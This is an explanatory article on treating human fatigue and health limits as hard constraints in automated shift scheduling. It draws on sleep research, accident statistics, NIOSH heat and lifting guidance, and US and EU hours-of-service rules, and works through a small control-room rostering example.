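# Human Fatigue and Health Limits as Hard Constraints on AI Scheduling Systems

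## What is a fatigue limit, and what does an automated scheduler do?

Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform that sets in when people have slept too little, stayed awake too long, worked at the wrong hour or worked too hard. Airlines, hospitals, railways and warehouses that run day and night cannot eliminate it, so governments and employers limit the hours that people work. Many of these employers now use a scheduler, which is software that decides or proposes who works when. It produces a roster, which lists the duties and rest periods for one person or a group over a given time. A scheduler typically looks for the cheapest roster that its rules allow, so whether people will be fit to work that roster depends on how accurately the rules reflect the effects of fatigue.

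### Where fatigue comes from

In *Cabin crew fatigue management*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, gives three sources of fatigue: lost sleep or long hours awake, the time of day, and workload.

The need for sleep builds from the moment of waking, and only sleep relieves it. Most adults need seven to nine hours a night. People who get six for several nights in a row accumulate a shortfall, and as it grows they also become worse at judging how impaired they are.

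The circadian rhythm, the body's roughly 24-hour cycle, lowers alertness from about 2 to 6 a.m. It also governs when a person can fall asleep. A night worker who goes to bed at 8 a.m. is tired enough to sleep but tends to wake early because the body is already moving towards its daytime state. The cycle follows daylight, so a few night shifts do not reverse it.

Heavy workloads tire people, while very light ones, such as watching a screen on which nothing happens, reveal sleepiness that was already there.

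ICAO counts the demands of all waking activities toward fatigue, including those outside work, such as a second job or caring for a sick child. An automated scheduler rarely has data on either.

### Body, rule and code

People often use the word "limit" for three things. One is the body's limit, the point past which a person can no longer do the task safely or recover before the next shift. This limit differs between people, and for the same person between a good week and a bad one, so nobody can tell from the time alone when someone has reached it.

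Legislators therefore regulate something countable instead. An hours-of-service rule is a legal limit on driving, flying or duty time, or a legal minimum of rest. The European Union's Working Time Directive, for example, sets a general minimum of 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, which anyone can check against a timesheet. The drawback of such a simple rule is that its cutoff is sharp while fatigue changes gradually, so a worker with ten hours and fifty minutes of rest is in much the same state as one with eleven. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, criticises aviation duty limits for treating everything inside the limit as safe and everything outside it as unsafe, regardless of the operation or crew member, though it accepts that they are adequate for some types of operation. ICAO's standards require states to set limits of this kind and allow them to offer airlines an alternative,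 the fatigue risk management system, in which an organisation continually finds, measures and reduces fatigue risk rather than only counting hours.

A programmer has to turn the legal text into a condition that a computer can test, and the condition may not match the law. Suppose the program checks only that 11 hours separate one shift from the next. It would accept a 16-hour shift followed by 11 hours off, which breaks the directive because only eight hours of that rest fall within the 24 hours that began with the shift. Even a roster that complies with the law can exhaust the person who works it.

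### Three workers and one week

A small invented example shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Chloe staff a control room seven days a week. Each day, one of them must work the day shift (07:00 to 15:00) and one the night shift (23:00 to 07:00), which makes 14 shifts a week. Another team covers 15:00 to 23:00.

The scheduler represents its choices as decision variables, one for each combination of worker, day and shift. The variable x(Ana, Monday, night) equals 1 if Ana works on Monday night and 0 if she does not. Three workers, seven days and two shifts give 42 variables. If exactly one person works each of the 14 shifts, there are 3^14, or 4,782,969, possible rosters.

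The scheduler chooses among them using an objective, a quantity to minimize or maximize. Here it minimizes cost. Ana costs €100 a shift, Ben €150, and Chloe, who comes from an agency, €200. The manager would also like nobody to work more than five shifts, and sets this as a soft constraint, a condition that the schedule may break but that adds a penalty to the objective when it does. Each shift beyond a person's fifth adds €60, which nobody is paid and which only makes the scheduler favor schedules with fewer extra shifts.

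The rest rule is a hard constraint, which every schedule the system issues must meet, whatever it costs. A day shift followed by the same day's night shift leaves eight hours of rest. A night shift followed by the next morning's day shift leaves none. Every other sequence leaves at least 16. So the 11-hour rule comes down to two inequalities, which must hold for every worker w and every day d:

x(w, d, day) + x(w, d, night) ≤ 1

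x(w, d, night) + x(w, d+1, day) ≤ 1

Without the rest rule, Ana fills five shifts at €100 and Ben five at €150. Ana is still the cheapest choice for the remaining four, because with the €60 added she counts as €160, against €200 for Chloe. Ana ends up with nine shifts. There are 2,002 ways to arrange that split over the week, and the objective gives them all the same cost. In every one, Ana has at least three rests shorter than 11 hours, and at least once she works a night shift and the following day shift back to back, 16 hours without a break. In one of them, she works every shift from Monday morning to Friday afternoon.

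If the rule returns as a soft constraint, with a €30 penalty for each short rest, the cheapest roster changes. Ana now works eight shifts, for instance days from Monday to Thursday and nights from Thursday to Sunday. On Thursday she leaves at 15:00 and returns at 23:00. Accepting that short rest lets her replace Chloe, which saves €40 for a €30 penalty. A ninth shift would save another €40 but add two more short rests, with penalties totaling €60, so the scheduler assigns her only eight.

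With the rule hard, nobody can work more than seven of the 14 shifts. Chloe gets two.

| Rest rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Short rests | Wages | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9 shifts | 5 | 0 | 3 or more | €1,650 | €1,890 |
| Soft, €30 each | 8 shifts | 5 | 1 | 1 | €1,750 | €1,960 |
| Hard | 7 shifts | 5 | 2 | 0 | €1,850 | €1,970 |

This week, any price above €40 would have produced the same roster as the hard rule. When Ben is on leave, the same short rest saves €100, so the price would have to be higher. The hard rule forbids the short rest however much it would save. But if Ben and Chloe are both away on one day, the problem becomes infeasible, meaning that no schedule satisfies every hard constraint. Someone then has to find a fourth worker, unless the firm has planned a buffer of spare staff.

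Even in the hard version, Ana works seven days in a row, 56 hours in all, because nobody wrote down a limit on consecutive days. The two inequalities also don't contain the number 11. If the three colleagues later take over the evening shift as well, the old code will allow someone to finish an evening shift at 23:00 and start a morning shift at 07:00, eight hours later.

### Planned hours and worked hours

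Everything so far concerns the planned roster. Suppose the manager publishes the hard version, with Ana on all seven day shifts and Chloe on Saturday and Sunday night. At 22:00 on Saturday, Chloe calls in sick. The supervisor phones Ana, who finished at 15:00 and is due back at 07:00. Ana comes in at 23:00, works the night, and stays for her own shift until Sunday afternoon. The planned roster still passes every test, but the hours Ana actually worked break the rule twice.

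If the scheduler also controls changes, the supervisor needs an override, which is a recorded decision by a named person to exceed a limit that the scheduler enforces. If the change is arranged entirely by telephone, the record may show only the plan. The same applies to smaller delays, such as when a relief arrives late or a delivery overruns. Fatigue depends on at least the full duty period, from reporting for work to being released, including any waiting.

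In practice, rest is also shorter than scheduled. Ana's eight hours off on the Thursday of the soft roster include two journeys, a meal and a wash. Her sleep opportunity, the part of a rest period in which a person can sleep, is perhaps five and a half hours. It also comes in the late afternoon and evening, when the body clock makes it hard to fall asleep.

Late schedule changes also make fatigue harder to prevent, because workers cannot sleep in advance for a night shift they have not yet been assigned. *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry* (Unruh, Haid and colleagues, 2022) describes software that predicts staffing needs from real-time data and assigns shifts at short notice. It draws on Moradi and Levy's argument that firms use this flexibility to pass the risk of over- or understaffing to their workers.

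### Kinds of scheduler

The control-room example calls for a mathematical solver, a program that searches for the best values of the decision variables under explicit constraints. One kind of solver uses linear programming, which expresses the objective and the constraints as sums, like the inequalities above, and looks for the best solution. When the variables must be yes or no, as they are here, the method is called integer linear programming. Constraint programming uses the constraints to rule out impossible combinations before it searches. Unruh and colleagues recommend it for tightly constrained problems, or when any workable roster will do. Heuristics are rules of thumb that find a decent roster quickly but do not guarantee the best one.

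Their own system, for logistics sites, uses constraint programming. Each employee may state up to four preferences about workstations, such as working alone or in a team. The program suggests several schedules, the manager picks one, and the employees give feedback after working it. They wrote in 2022 that AI had hardly entered scheduling. That claim is now out of date, and it always depended on how AI is defined, since they class constraint programming as a branch of AI.

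Learned systems are trained on past rosters or many simulated weeks until their output scores well, rather than solving each week's problem from written conditions. Unless engineers add a limit separately, it may exist only as a tendency learned in training. Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent can read Chloe's message on Saturday night, look up who is free, write to Ana and change the roster, with or without using a solver.

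Delivery and ride platforms depart furthest from the weekly roster. They assign tasks minute by minute, and a working day consists of whatever tasks the worker accepts. There may be no planned hours to compare with the hours worked, and a test for 11 hours between shifts means little until someone defines when a courier's shift ends. Waiting between tasks makes that harder to define. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti, Jelenko and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of platform work that found irregular, unpredictable hours with unpaid waiting in between. That waiting is time awake, whether or not anyone counts it as work. If a courier rides for two platforms, each company's data also covers only part of the day.

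### How common automated scheduling is

In a 2024 survey, 10% of employees in the EU reported that a computer program determines their working hours, according to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. A program allocates tasks for 18% and monitors performance for 19%. These shares may well be higher now. Automated scheduling is most common in transport, where 18% of workers report it, according to Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which draws on the same survey.

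Surveys of firms give larger numbers, partly because they cover a wider range of tools. A Eurobarometer poll published in October 2026 found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, which covers any digital system that helps managers organise staff. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 30% of those users apply the tools to logistics, planning and staff scheduling combined. That is about one in eight of the companies surveyed.

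The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on responses from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of American firms had at least one tool for instructing workers, compared with 69% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 25% in Japan. Allocating work schedules is one of four uses in that category, and the tools need not involve AI, so these figures are upper bounds on the share of firms that use automated scheduling.

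The employees' figure, by contrast, is probably too low. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 90% of companies in the Eurobarometer poll said people take the decisions, and that only 2% of decisions were fully automated. A worker whose manager approves a roster made by software may well answer that the manager sets the hours. But in the control-room example, with the rest rule missing, the manager would have approved one roster out of 2,002 without seeing the others.

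## What are the body's limits, and how sharp are they?

The control-room scheduler enforced 11 hours between shifts because European law requires it, though nothing in the body changes at exactly 11 hours. Evidence for any such limit has to come from sleep experiments, accident records, and the health effects of years of hard work.

### Lost sleep

In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. They randomly assigned some to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 days, and kept others awake for three nights. Their measures included lapses of attention, which sleep researchers usually define as reactions slower than half a second, long enough for a truck at 90 km/h to travel 12.5 metres.

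In a two-week study, people who spent four or six hours in bed each night got worse at every task as the days went by. By the end, their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Most participants did not notice their decline. They felt sleepier after the first short nights, but their sleepiness ratings then barely rose, and people on four hours felt about as sleepy as people on six. A worker on the tenth day of a roster that leaves too little time for sleep may therefore honestly tell her supervisor that she has got used to it, even as her performance continues to decline.

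Lapses rose almost linearly with the total time people spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. That figure is as close as sleep research comes to a measured threshold, but its standard error of 0.73 hours gives a range of roughly 14.4 to 17.3 hours. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18, which exceeds the threshold by 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. With four hours in bed, the two-week excess is about 58 hours. A scheduler could keep this running total if it had data on how long people sleep, but it only has data on how long they are off work.

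A night without sleep does more damage per hour of sleep lost than several shortened nights, and researchers disagreed over whether a running total can explain the difference. The sleep researcher Charles Czeisler, commenting on the experiment, treated long unbroken wakefulness as a separate factor. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) replied that accumulated excess wakefulness explains both patterns.

A later experiment gives a scheduler reason to track both hours awake and accumulated sleep loss. For three weeks, volunteers lived on "days" of 42.85 hours, with 32.85 hours awake and ten in bed. The body clock cannot adjust to a cycle that long, so the volunteers were awake and asleep at every phase of their circadian rhythm. This let the researchers separate the effects of time of day, hours awake and accumulated sleep loss. Ten hours in bed restored attention for the first several hours after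 waking, but attention then declined faster as the weeks of short sleep added up, especially during the biological night. A worker can therefore pass an alertness test at the start of a night shift and still be impaired by the end of it.

Short trials can also mislead. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* (2022) compared five and 6.5 hours of sleep a night and found that lapses increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate hardly changed at 6.5 hours but more than doubled at five. An employer who tested a roster for only one week would have missed the difference.

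Sleep recordings do not reliably warn of impaired attention either. In *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* (2025), young adults' sleep patterns returned to normal after one or two eight-hour nights, and a second round of short nights generally disturbed them no more than the first. In the 2003 experiment, recordings barely changed over the 14 nights while performance kept declining. A normal sleep-tracker reading therefore does not prove that a worker's attention has recovered.

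### Hours awake and blood alcohol

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of staying awake with those of alcohol, which most countries already limit in drivers. Forty people took a test of hand-eye coordination repeatedly, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, summarizes this and similar work as showing that being awake for 17 hours is like having a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and 24 hours is like 0.10%. Drivers in the United States are legally drunk at 0.08%, and some other countries set the line at 0.05% or lower.

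Researchers in Australia repeated the comparison with more tests on 39 people, most of them from a road transport company. Performance matched the 0.05% level after 16.9 to 18.6 hours awake, depending on the test, and the 0.10% level after 17.7 to 19.7 hours, well short of 24. The method may explain part of that gap, because the researchers examined the hours from 19:00 to 05:00 and left out of the average anyone whose performance did not fall to the alcohol benchmark in that time. More than three-quarters of people reached the 0.05% level on some tests, but about 40% did on others, and logical reasoning hardly declined.

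The popular comparison of 17 hours awake to a blood alcohol level of 0.05% thus applies to susceptible people doing fairly simple tasks late in the evening after a normal night's sleep. It is still useful for checking a roster. Someone who gets up at 06:00 has been awake for 17 hours at 23:00, and if their duty ends then, the drive home adds to that time.

### Accidents by hour, clock and night

Accident rates at work begin to rise after about nine hours on duty. Studies have found that they double after 12 hours and triple by 16. For driving, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hours of Service and Driver Fatigue* (2011) shows in more detail how risk changes with time at work. In it, Jovanis, Wu and Chen compared the logs of 542 truck drivers who had crashed with those of 1,022 drivers from the same companies, terminals and months who had not.

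| Hour of driving | Drivers still on the road | Crashes | Crashes per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1,462 | 52 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 1,238 | 54 | 4.4 |
| 6th | 955 | 52 | 5.4 |
| 8th | 629 | 55 | 8.7 |
| 10th | 231 | 25 | 10.8 |
| 11th | 66 | 16 | 24.2 |

The researchers deliberately included far more crashes than a normal sample would hold, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. The jump in the last row is based on 16 crashes. The rise was clearest among drivers who shuttle mixed freight between company terminals. Among drivers carrying full loads for one customer, it appeared mainly in certain working patterns, including daytime ones where long hours extended into evening traffic, so congestion may explain some of the rise. Taking two breaks during a trip was associated with 32% lower crash odds for full-load drivers and 51% lower odds for terminal-to-terminal drivers.

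Time of day matters at least as much as hours worked. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) describes a field study of 80 long-haul drivers in which time of day had the strongest influence on drowsiness, while hours of daytime driving predicted it poorly. It also cites an analysis of crashes in Washington State, where drivers who had driven for more than eight hours had 1.8 times the crash risk of those who had driven for two or less. These findings are compatible because drivers also crash for reasons other than drowsiness.

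No one knows how many crashes fatigue causes. The National Academies panel compared estimates ranging from 1.5% of fatal truck crashes, based on police reports, to 31% of 182 crashes that killed the truck driver, and found none reliable. A study that the US truck regulator announced in November 2025 may provide better data. The regulator wants records from 60 carriers, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA to study impact of HOS regs on crash risk* (2025), and the U.S. Department of Transportation plans to link duty logs with crashes and inspection violations.

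For successive night shifts, the usual reference is Folkard and Tucker's *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), which pools several studies of accidents and injuries. Compared with the first night, risk was about 6% higher on the second, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. If those averages hold, 12 nights worked in blocks of four carry about 7% more risk than the same 12 nights in blocks of three. This is a modest increase, and the figures don't show a safety threshold at the fourth night.

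### When longer rest goes with more fatigue

At a South African road freight company, longer breaks were associated with less driver fatigue only up to 24 hours. *Fatigue risk associated with extended off-duty periods and circadian misalignment* (Mouton, Goedhals-Gerber and De Bod, 2025) matched four weeks of drivers' schedules with alerts from fatigue monitors in the trucks. The odds of a fatigue event were 47% lower after breaks of 12 to 24 hours than after breaks of nine to 12 hours. Relative to the same nine-to-12-hour baseline, the odds were 2.6 times as high after 24 to 48 hours off and 4.2 times as high after more than 48 hours.

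The high rate of false alerts, 78.6% of those that the company classified, does not by itself explain the fourfold difference between groups, because random errors would obscure a difference rather than create one that large. The American crash study, which did not depend on alerts, also found higher crash odds among drivers returning from 34 hours or more off.

The statistical model may exaggerate the effect of a long break because it holds the number of night hours in the break constant, although a longer break contains more nights. A 60-hour weekend has 12 more hours between midnight and six than a single night off. Each of those hours lowers the odds by about 5%, which brings the 4.2 down to roughly 2.3, still a large increase.

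How drivers spend their time off is a better explanation. A company executive described men who go home to another province, travel back by taxi on their last day off, sleep two or three hours and get into a truck. The body clock may also contribute, since drivers who have slept at night for several days then have to work through the night. Each hour worked between midnight and 6 a.m. during the previous week raised the odds of a fatigue event by 19%. But the body clock cannot fully explain the pattern, because in the American data some drivers had higher crash odds even when they returned to work during the day.

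Another possible explanation is that the most easily tired drivers got the longest breaks, which would make the breaks look harmful even if they helped. The company often gave paid leave or a different roster to drivers who had frequent fatigue events. Mouton and colleagues do not pursue this explanation, and they cannot rule it out because their model has no term for the individual driver. They also had no data on sleep or on how long someone had been driving when an alert came.

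These findings do not support shorter rest. For breaks shorter than South Africa's legal minimum of nine hours, the plausible range ran from one-eleventh to more than four times the baseline odds, so the data don't show whether such breaks are safe. A scheduler could more sensibly treat the first shift after a long absence as risky, avoid scheduling it at night, and count how much of each rest period falls between midnight and 6 a.m.

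### Long weeks and years of night work

Some harm builds up over years. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that working 55 hours or more a week led to 745,000 deaths from stroke and ischaemic heart disease in 2016. Compared with people working 35 to 40 hours a week, those working at least 55 had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease.

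The researchers' top category begins at 55 hours a week, but for stroke, the estimated increase was already 4% at 41 to 48 hours and 13% at 49 to 54, although the 4% figure is compatible with no effect. The deaths also reflect long exposure. A decade of 56-hour weeks is different from a single one like Ana's in the control room, so this evidence supports a cap on average hours over several months better than a cap on any single week.

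Garde and colleagues (2020), in *How to schedule night shift work in order to reduce health and safety risks*, offer numbers that a programmer can use directly. They recommend at most three night shifts in a row, at least 11 hours between shifts, and shifts of no more than nine hours. During pregnancy they advise no more than one night shift a week, because of the risk of miscarriage. In the notation of the control-room example, the first of these becomes

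x(w, d, night) + x(w, d+1, night) + x(w, d+2, night) + x(w, d+3, night) ≤ 3

for every worker w and every day d. It would have rejected the roster in which Ana worked nights from Thursday to Sunday. The pregnancy limit is harder to program, because the scheduler needs to know something that the worker may not have told anyone. Garde and colleagues also allow for exceptions on oil rigs and other isolated sites, where people can adapt more fully to sleeping by day.

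### Heat, lifting and repetition

A well-rested worker can still collapse from heat. NIOSH sets its heat limits by wet-bulb globe temperature, which combines air temperature, humidity, radiant heat and wind. For people used to the heat, the limit in degrees Celsius is 56.7 − 11.5 × log10(M), where M is the body's heat production in watts. For people who are not used to it, the limit is 59.9 − 14.1 × log10(M). Moderate work produces about 300 watts, which gives limits of 28.2 and 25.0 degrees respectively. The same task in the same conditions can therefore be acceptable for one worker and too much for a new colleague who is not yet used to the heat.

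The scheduler needs a record of each worker's recent heat exposure. NIOSH advises that new workers spend no more than 20% of the normal time in the heat on their first day and add at most 20% each day after that. Experienced workers returning from an absence can start at 50%, then go to 60%, 80% and 100%. A scheduler that gives a returning worker a full shift in a heatwave to fill a gap may satisfy every rest rule and still put that person in danger.

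For lifting, NIOSH multiplies a starting weight of 23 kg by six factors, each of which is 1 in ideal conditions and smaller otherwise. Suppose a warehouse worker lifts 8 kg boxes from a low pallet onto a bench, four times a minute:

- The hands are 40 cm in front of the ankles: 25/40 = 0.625.
- The lift starts 30 cm above the floor: 1 − 0.003 × |30 − 75| = 0.865.
- The box travels 70 cm upward: 0.82 + 4.5/70 = 0.884.
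- The worker twists by 30 degrees: 1 − 0.0032 × 30 = 0.904.
- The boxes have good handles: 1.

Together these factors reduce 23 kg to 9.9 kg. The sixth factor comes from a table and depends on how often and for how long the person lifts. The lifting index is the actual load divided by the recommended weight, and a value above 1 indicates a raised risk of back pain.

| Time spent lifting | Factor | Recommended weight | Index for an 8 kg box |
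|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 0.84 | 8.3 kg | 0.96 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 0.72 | 7.2 kg | 1.12 |
| 2 to 8 hours | 0.45 | 4.5 kg | 1.79 |

The box, the bench and the pace are the same in every row. Only the length of the assignment differs, and the scheduler sets that. The one-hour row also assumes that the worker then does light work for at least as long as the assignment lasted. A back tires gradually, but the values in the table drop abruptly at 60 minutes because its designers needed categories.

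The British safety regulator's assessment tool for repetitive tasks scores movements, force and posture, then multiplies the total by 1 for four to eight hours of work, by 0.75 for two to four hours and by 0.5 for less than two. A task that scores 20 over a full shift, near the top of the medium band, scores 10 if done for less than two hours, which is in the low band. Rotating people between tasks can therefore help, but only if the tasks load different parts of the body. A scheduler that records scanning and packing as separate jobs may move a worker from one to the other even though both load the same wrist.

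### How much people differ

All of these curves are averages. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions at least two weeks apart. Before two of those sessions, the volunteers spent 12 hours a night in bed for a week. Across these two sessions, stable differences between individuals accounted for 67.5% to 92.2% of the variation in results, depending on the test, which means that people who coped badly the first time tended to cope badly the second time.

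The volunteers' results varied widely on a 20-minute attention test, with a standard deviation between people of about 17 lapses. A real workforce probably varies more, because these volunteers were unusually alike. All were healthy people aged 21 to 38 who slept regularly and had no strong preference for mornings or evenings.

Employers cannot easily find out who is vulnerable. The researchers found that age, sex, sleep habits, body-clock timing and personality mostly did not explain the differences. Asking people how sleepy they feel is not a reliable test either, because how sleepy people felt and how many lapses they had turned out to be largely separate traits.

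### What makes a limit hard

Since risk rises gradually and people differ, someone has to decide how much risk to accept and for whom. The lifting equation's designers openly chose a weight that about 75% of women and 99% of men would find acceptable. Rules on working hours involve the same kind of decision, usually without a stated percentage. Research can estimate how much a fourth night shift raises the risk of accidents, but it cannot determine whether a hospital or factory should accept that increase.

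A rest that is ten minutes short does little harm, but lost sleep adds up. If minimum rest is a soft constraint, a scheduler that optimizes for savings will cut those ten minutes whenever the savings outweigh the penalty, and it may cut them from the same person week after week. People losing sleep are poor judges of their own decline, so they may not complain in time. A hard constraint can prevent these repeated cuts even though its exact position is a matter of choice, just as a speed limit can be strict without marking a physical threshold.

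Limits may need to be stricter for scheduling software than for human planners, because software can turn a maximum that planners reached only in emergencies into the normal week for whoever is cheapest. Ana, for example, worked seven shifts in the control room because that was the most the rest rule allowed.

Even a hard limit on weekly hours does not protect sleep between midnight and six, and no rule based on averages protects the person who tires fastest. The scheduling system should therefore take a worker's report of being unfit into account even if the roster passes every test. But a worker feeling fine is not evidence that the limit can be exceeded.

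## What do the hours rules for trucks, aircraft and trains allow?

Transport has some of the most detailed hours-of-service rules. They limit driving or flying time, time since reporting for work, and total hours over a week or more, and they set minimum rest periods. A scheduler needs the exact definitions as well as the numbers, because a 14-hour limit can mean different things in different rules.

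### The clocks in an American truck

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking in the United States. Under its rule for trucks that carry goods, as set out in FMCSA (2021), a driver must take ten consecutive hours off duty before starting a shift. Four clocks then apply:

- **Driving:** at most 11 hours before the next ten-hour rest.
- **Time since coming on duty:** no driving after the 14th hour. Meals and waiting do not stop this clock.
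- **Driving without a break:** after eight hours of driving, the driver must stop driving for at least 30 consecutive minutes.
- **Running total:** no driving after 60 hours on duty in seven consecutive days, or after 70 hours in eight days if the company runs trucks every day. A rest of at least 34 hours sets this total back to zero.

A driver who reaches any of the four limits must stop driving but may keep doing other work. For example, a driver whose 14 hours have run out may legally spend another three hours unloading, so a program that treats 14 hours as the longest permitted shift is stricter than the law. Loading, inspections and paperwork also count toward the running total, so a program that counts only driving would allow more hours than the law does. In a study of 97 drivers summarized by the National Academies, driving took up 66% of the workday and other work 23%. At that ratio,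 70 hours on duty include about 52 hours of driving.

The limits apply "regardless of the number of motor carriers using the driver's services", so a scheduler at one company also needs to know the hours a driver has worked for any other.

Drivers with a bed in the cab, called a sleeper berth, may split the ten hours of rest into two parts. One part must be at least seven hours in the berth, the other at least two hours, and together they must total at least ten. Neither part counts toward the 14 hours. Suppose a driver starts at 06:00, drives for five hours, rests from 11:00 to 14:00, drives for six hours, and sleeps in the berth from 20:00 to 03:00. Her hours now count from 14:00, when her first rest ended. She has used six of her 11 driving hours since then and may drive until 08:00. This roster is legal, even though she drives for 16 of its 26 hours. A scheduler that accepts only ten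 unbroken hours of rest would wrongly reject it.

### Exceptions for weather, Christmas and bees

The eCFR, the continuously updated text of the federal regulations, lists the exceptions in 23 lettered paragraphs of *Scope of rules in this part*. A driver who meets adverse conditions may drive for up to two hours beyond the usual limits to finish the run or reach a safe place. This extension applies only to weather or traffic that the driver and the dispatcher could not reasonably have known about in advance, so a scheduler cannot plan on using it. In an emergency, drivers may also finish a run that they could reasonably have completed without it.

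When a governor or FMCSA declares a regional emergency, drivers providing direct help are automatically exempt from the hours limits for 14 days. In January, FMCSA (2026) proposed restoring the 30-day period that applied before a 2023 rule shortened it.

Other exceptions depend on the trade, the place or the season. From December 10 to 25, the driving, rest and running-total limits do not apply to drivers who only make local deliveries from shops or catalog businesses to customers, within 100 air miles (185 km) of base. Drivers who carry crops within 150 air miles during planting and harvest have no federal hours limits. In Alaska, the limits are 15 hours of driving and 20 hours on duty. A driver hauling live bees does not need the half-hour break. A driver who has returned to base after each of the last five shifts may extend the 14-hour limit to 16 hours, normally no more than once a week.

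FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) loosened several of these provisions. Drivers previously needed a break after eight hours on duty. They now need one only after eight hours of driving, and half an hour of unloading counts as the break, so the law no longer requires any rest during a shift.

None of these exceptions reflects a difference in how quickly people tire. An employer can keep the ordinary limits in its scheduler even when the law suspends them.

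### European trucks, pilots and train crews

The table gives the main limits for five groups. The pilot limits are for two-pilot crews that are used to local time.

| Group | Limit on one shift | Minimum daily rest | Longer periods | Room for delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck drivers | 11 h driving, all within 14 h | 10 h | 60 h on duty in 7 days or 70 h in 8 | 2 h for unforeseen conditions |
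| EU truck drivers | 9 h driving, or 10 h twice a week | 11 h, or 9 h up to three times between weekly rests | 56 h driving in a week, 90 h in two weeks | 1 to 2 h to get home or to base for weekly rest |
| US airline pilots | 9 to 14 h flight duty | 10 h, including an 8 h sleep opportunity | 60 h flight duty in 7 days | Up to 2 h before takeoff |
| EU airline pilots | 9 to 13 h flight duty | 12 h at home, 10 h away, or the length of the last duty if longer | 60 h duty in 7 days, 190 h in 28 days | Up to 2 h |
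| US freight train crews | 12 h on duty | 10 h undisturbed | 276 h a month, and 48 h off after 6 days in a row | Accidents and delays that the railroad could not foresee |

The European truck rule, Regulation 561/2006, also requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A driver may split the break into 15 minutes followed by 30. Parts of the regulation are ambiguous, which matters when someone turns it into code.

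For pilots, the limit on flight duty depends on when they report. Part 117 of the US aviation rules allows a crew making one or two flights 14 hours of flight duty if it reports between 07:00 and 11:59, 12 hours if it reports at 05:00, and nine if it reports between midnight and 03:59. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also varies the limit by report time, allowing 13 hours for crews that report between 06:00 and 13:29 and 11 hours for those that report between 17:00 and 04:59. Both sets of rules have lower limits for crews that make many flights.

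These lookup tables account for the circadian rhythm only crudely. For example, the US limit jumps from nine hours to ten at 04:00. But unlike the American truck limits, the tables reflect that an hour at night is more tiring than one at noon.

American pilots must also declare themselves fit before a flight. Their weekly rest is 30 hours. Europe requires 36 hours, including two local nights, and the rules that India phased in from 2025 require 48. Part 117 covers passenger flights, but cargo airlines may stay under older rules, although cargo pilots do much of their flying at night.

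American rail law adds a third category of time, which railroaders call limbo time, that counts as neither duty nor rest. When a freight crew's 12 hours expire far from a station, the crew must stop work and wait for a ride, and both the wait and the ride are limbo time. If they last three hours in total, the crew gets home 15 hours after reporting and must have 13 hours off instead of ten. A programmer could easily miss this category, and a scheduler with only "on duty" and "off duty" will get either the shift or the rest wrong. Passenger railroads have separate rules, which also require them to test some schedules with a fatigue model.

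### A legal week of 21.5-hour days

Suppose an American truck driver starts work at 06:00 on Monday after several days off, for a company that runs trucks every day. His only work is driving. He drives for 11 hours, takes the half-hour break off duty and then rests for ten hours. This cycle takes 21.5 hours, so each shift starts two and a half hours earlier by the clock than the one before.

| Start | End | Shift hours between 02:00 and 06:00 | Hours of the next rest between midnight and 06:00 | Total on duty |
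|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 06:00 | Mon 17:30 | 0 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Tue 03:30 | Tue 15:00 | 2.5 | 1 | 22 |
| Wed 01:00 | Wed 12:30 | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| Wed 22:30 | Thu 10:00 | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| Thu 20:00 | Fri 07:30 | 4 | 0 | 55 |
| Fri 17:30 | Sat 05:00 | 3 | 1 | 66 |
| Sat 15:00 | Sat 19:00 | 0 | 11 | 70 |

Every shift is legal as long as he takes his break by the eighth hour of driving. He has exactly 10 hours off before each shift, never drives for more than 11 hours, and finishes well within the 14-hour window.

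He reaches the 70-hour limit at 19:00 on Saturday, four hours into his seventh shift, because six full shifts use up 66 hours. If he spent each half-hour break unloading, every full shift would count as 11.5 hours and he would reach the limit at 16:00. At a company that does not run trucks every day, the limit is 60 hours, and he would reach it at 22:30 on Friday.

A 34-hour rest that starts at 19:00 on Saturday ends at 05:00 on Monday. The driver can then start another 70 hours, one hour earlier than he started the week before. The European limit of 90 driving hours in two weeks would allow him an average of 45 a week.

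From 2013, this long rest also had to include two periods from 01:00 to 05:00. Congress suspended the extra conditions in December 2014, according to an archived copy of FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*. The driver's rest would have met the 01:00 to 05:00 requirement to the minute, but it might still not have been enough. In a laboratory study of 27 people that the National Academies describe, a 34-hour break restored attention less well in those who worked at night than in those who worked by day.

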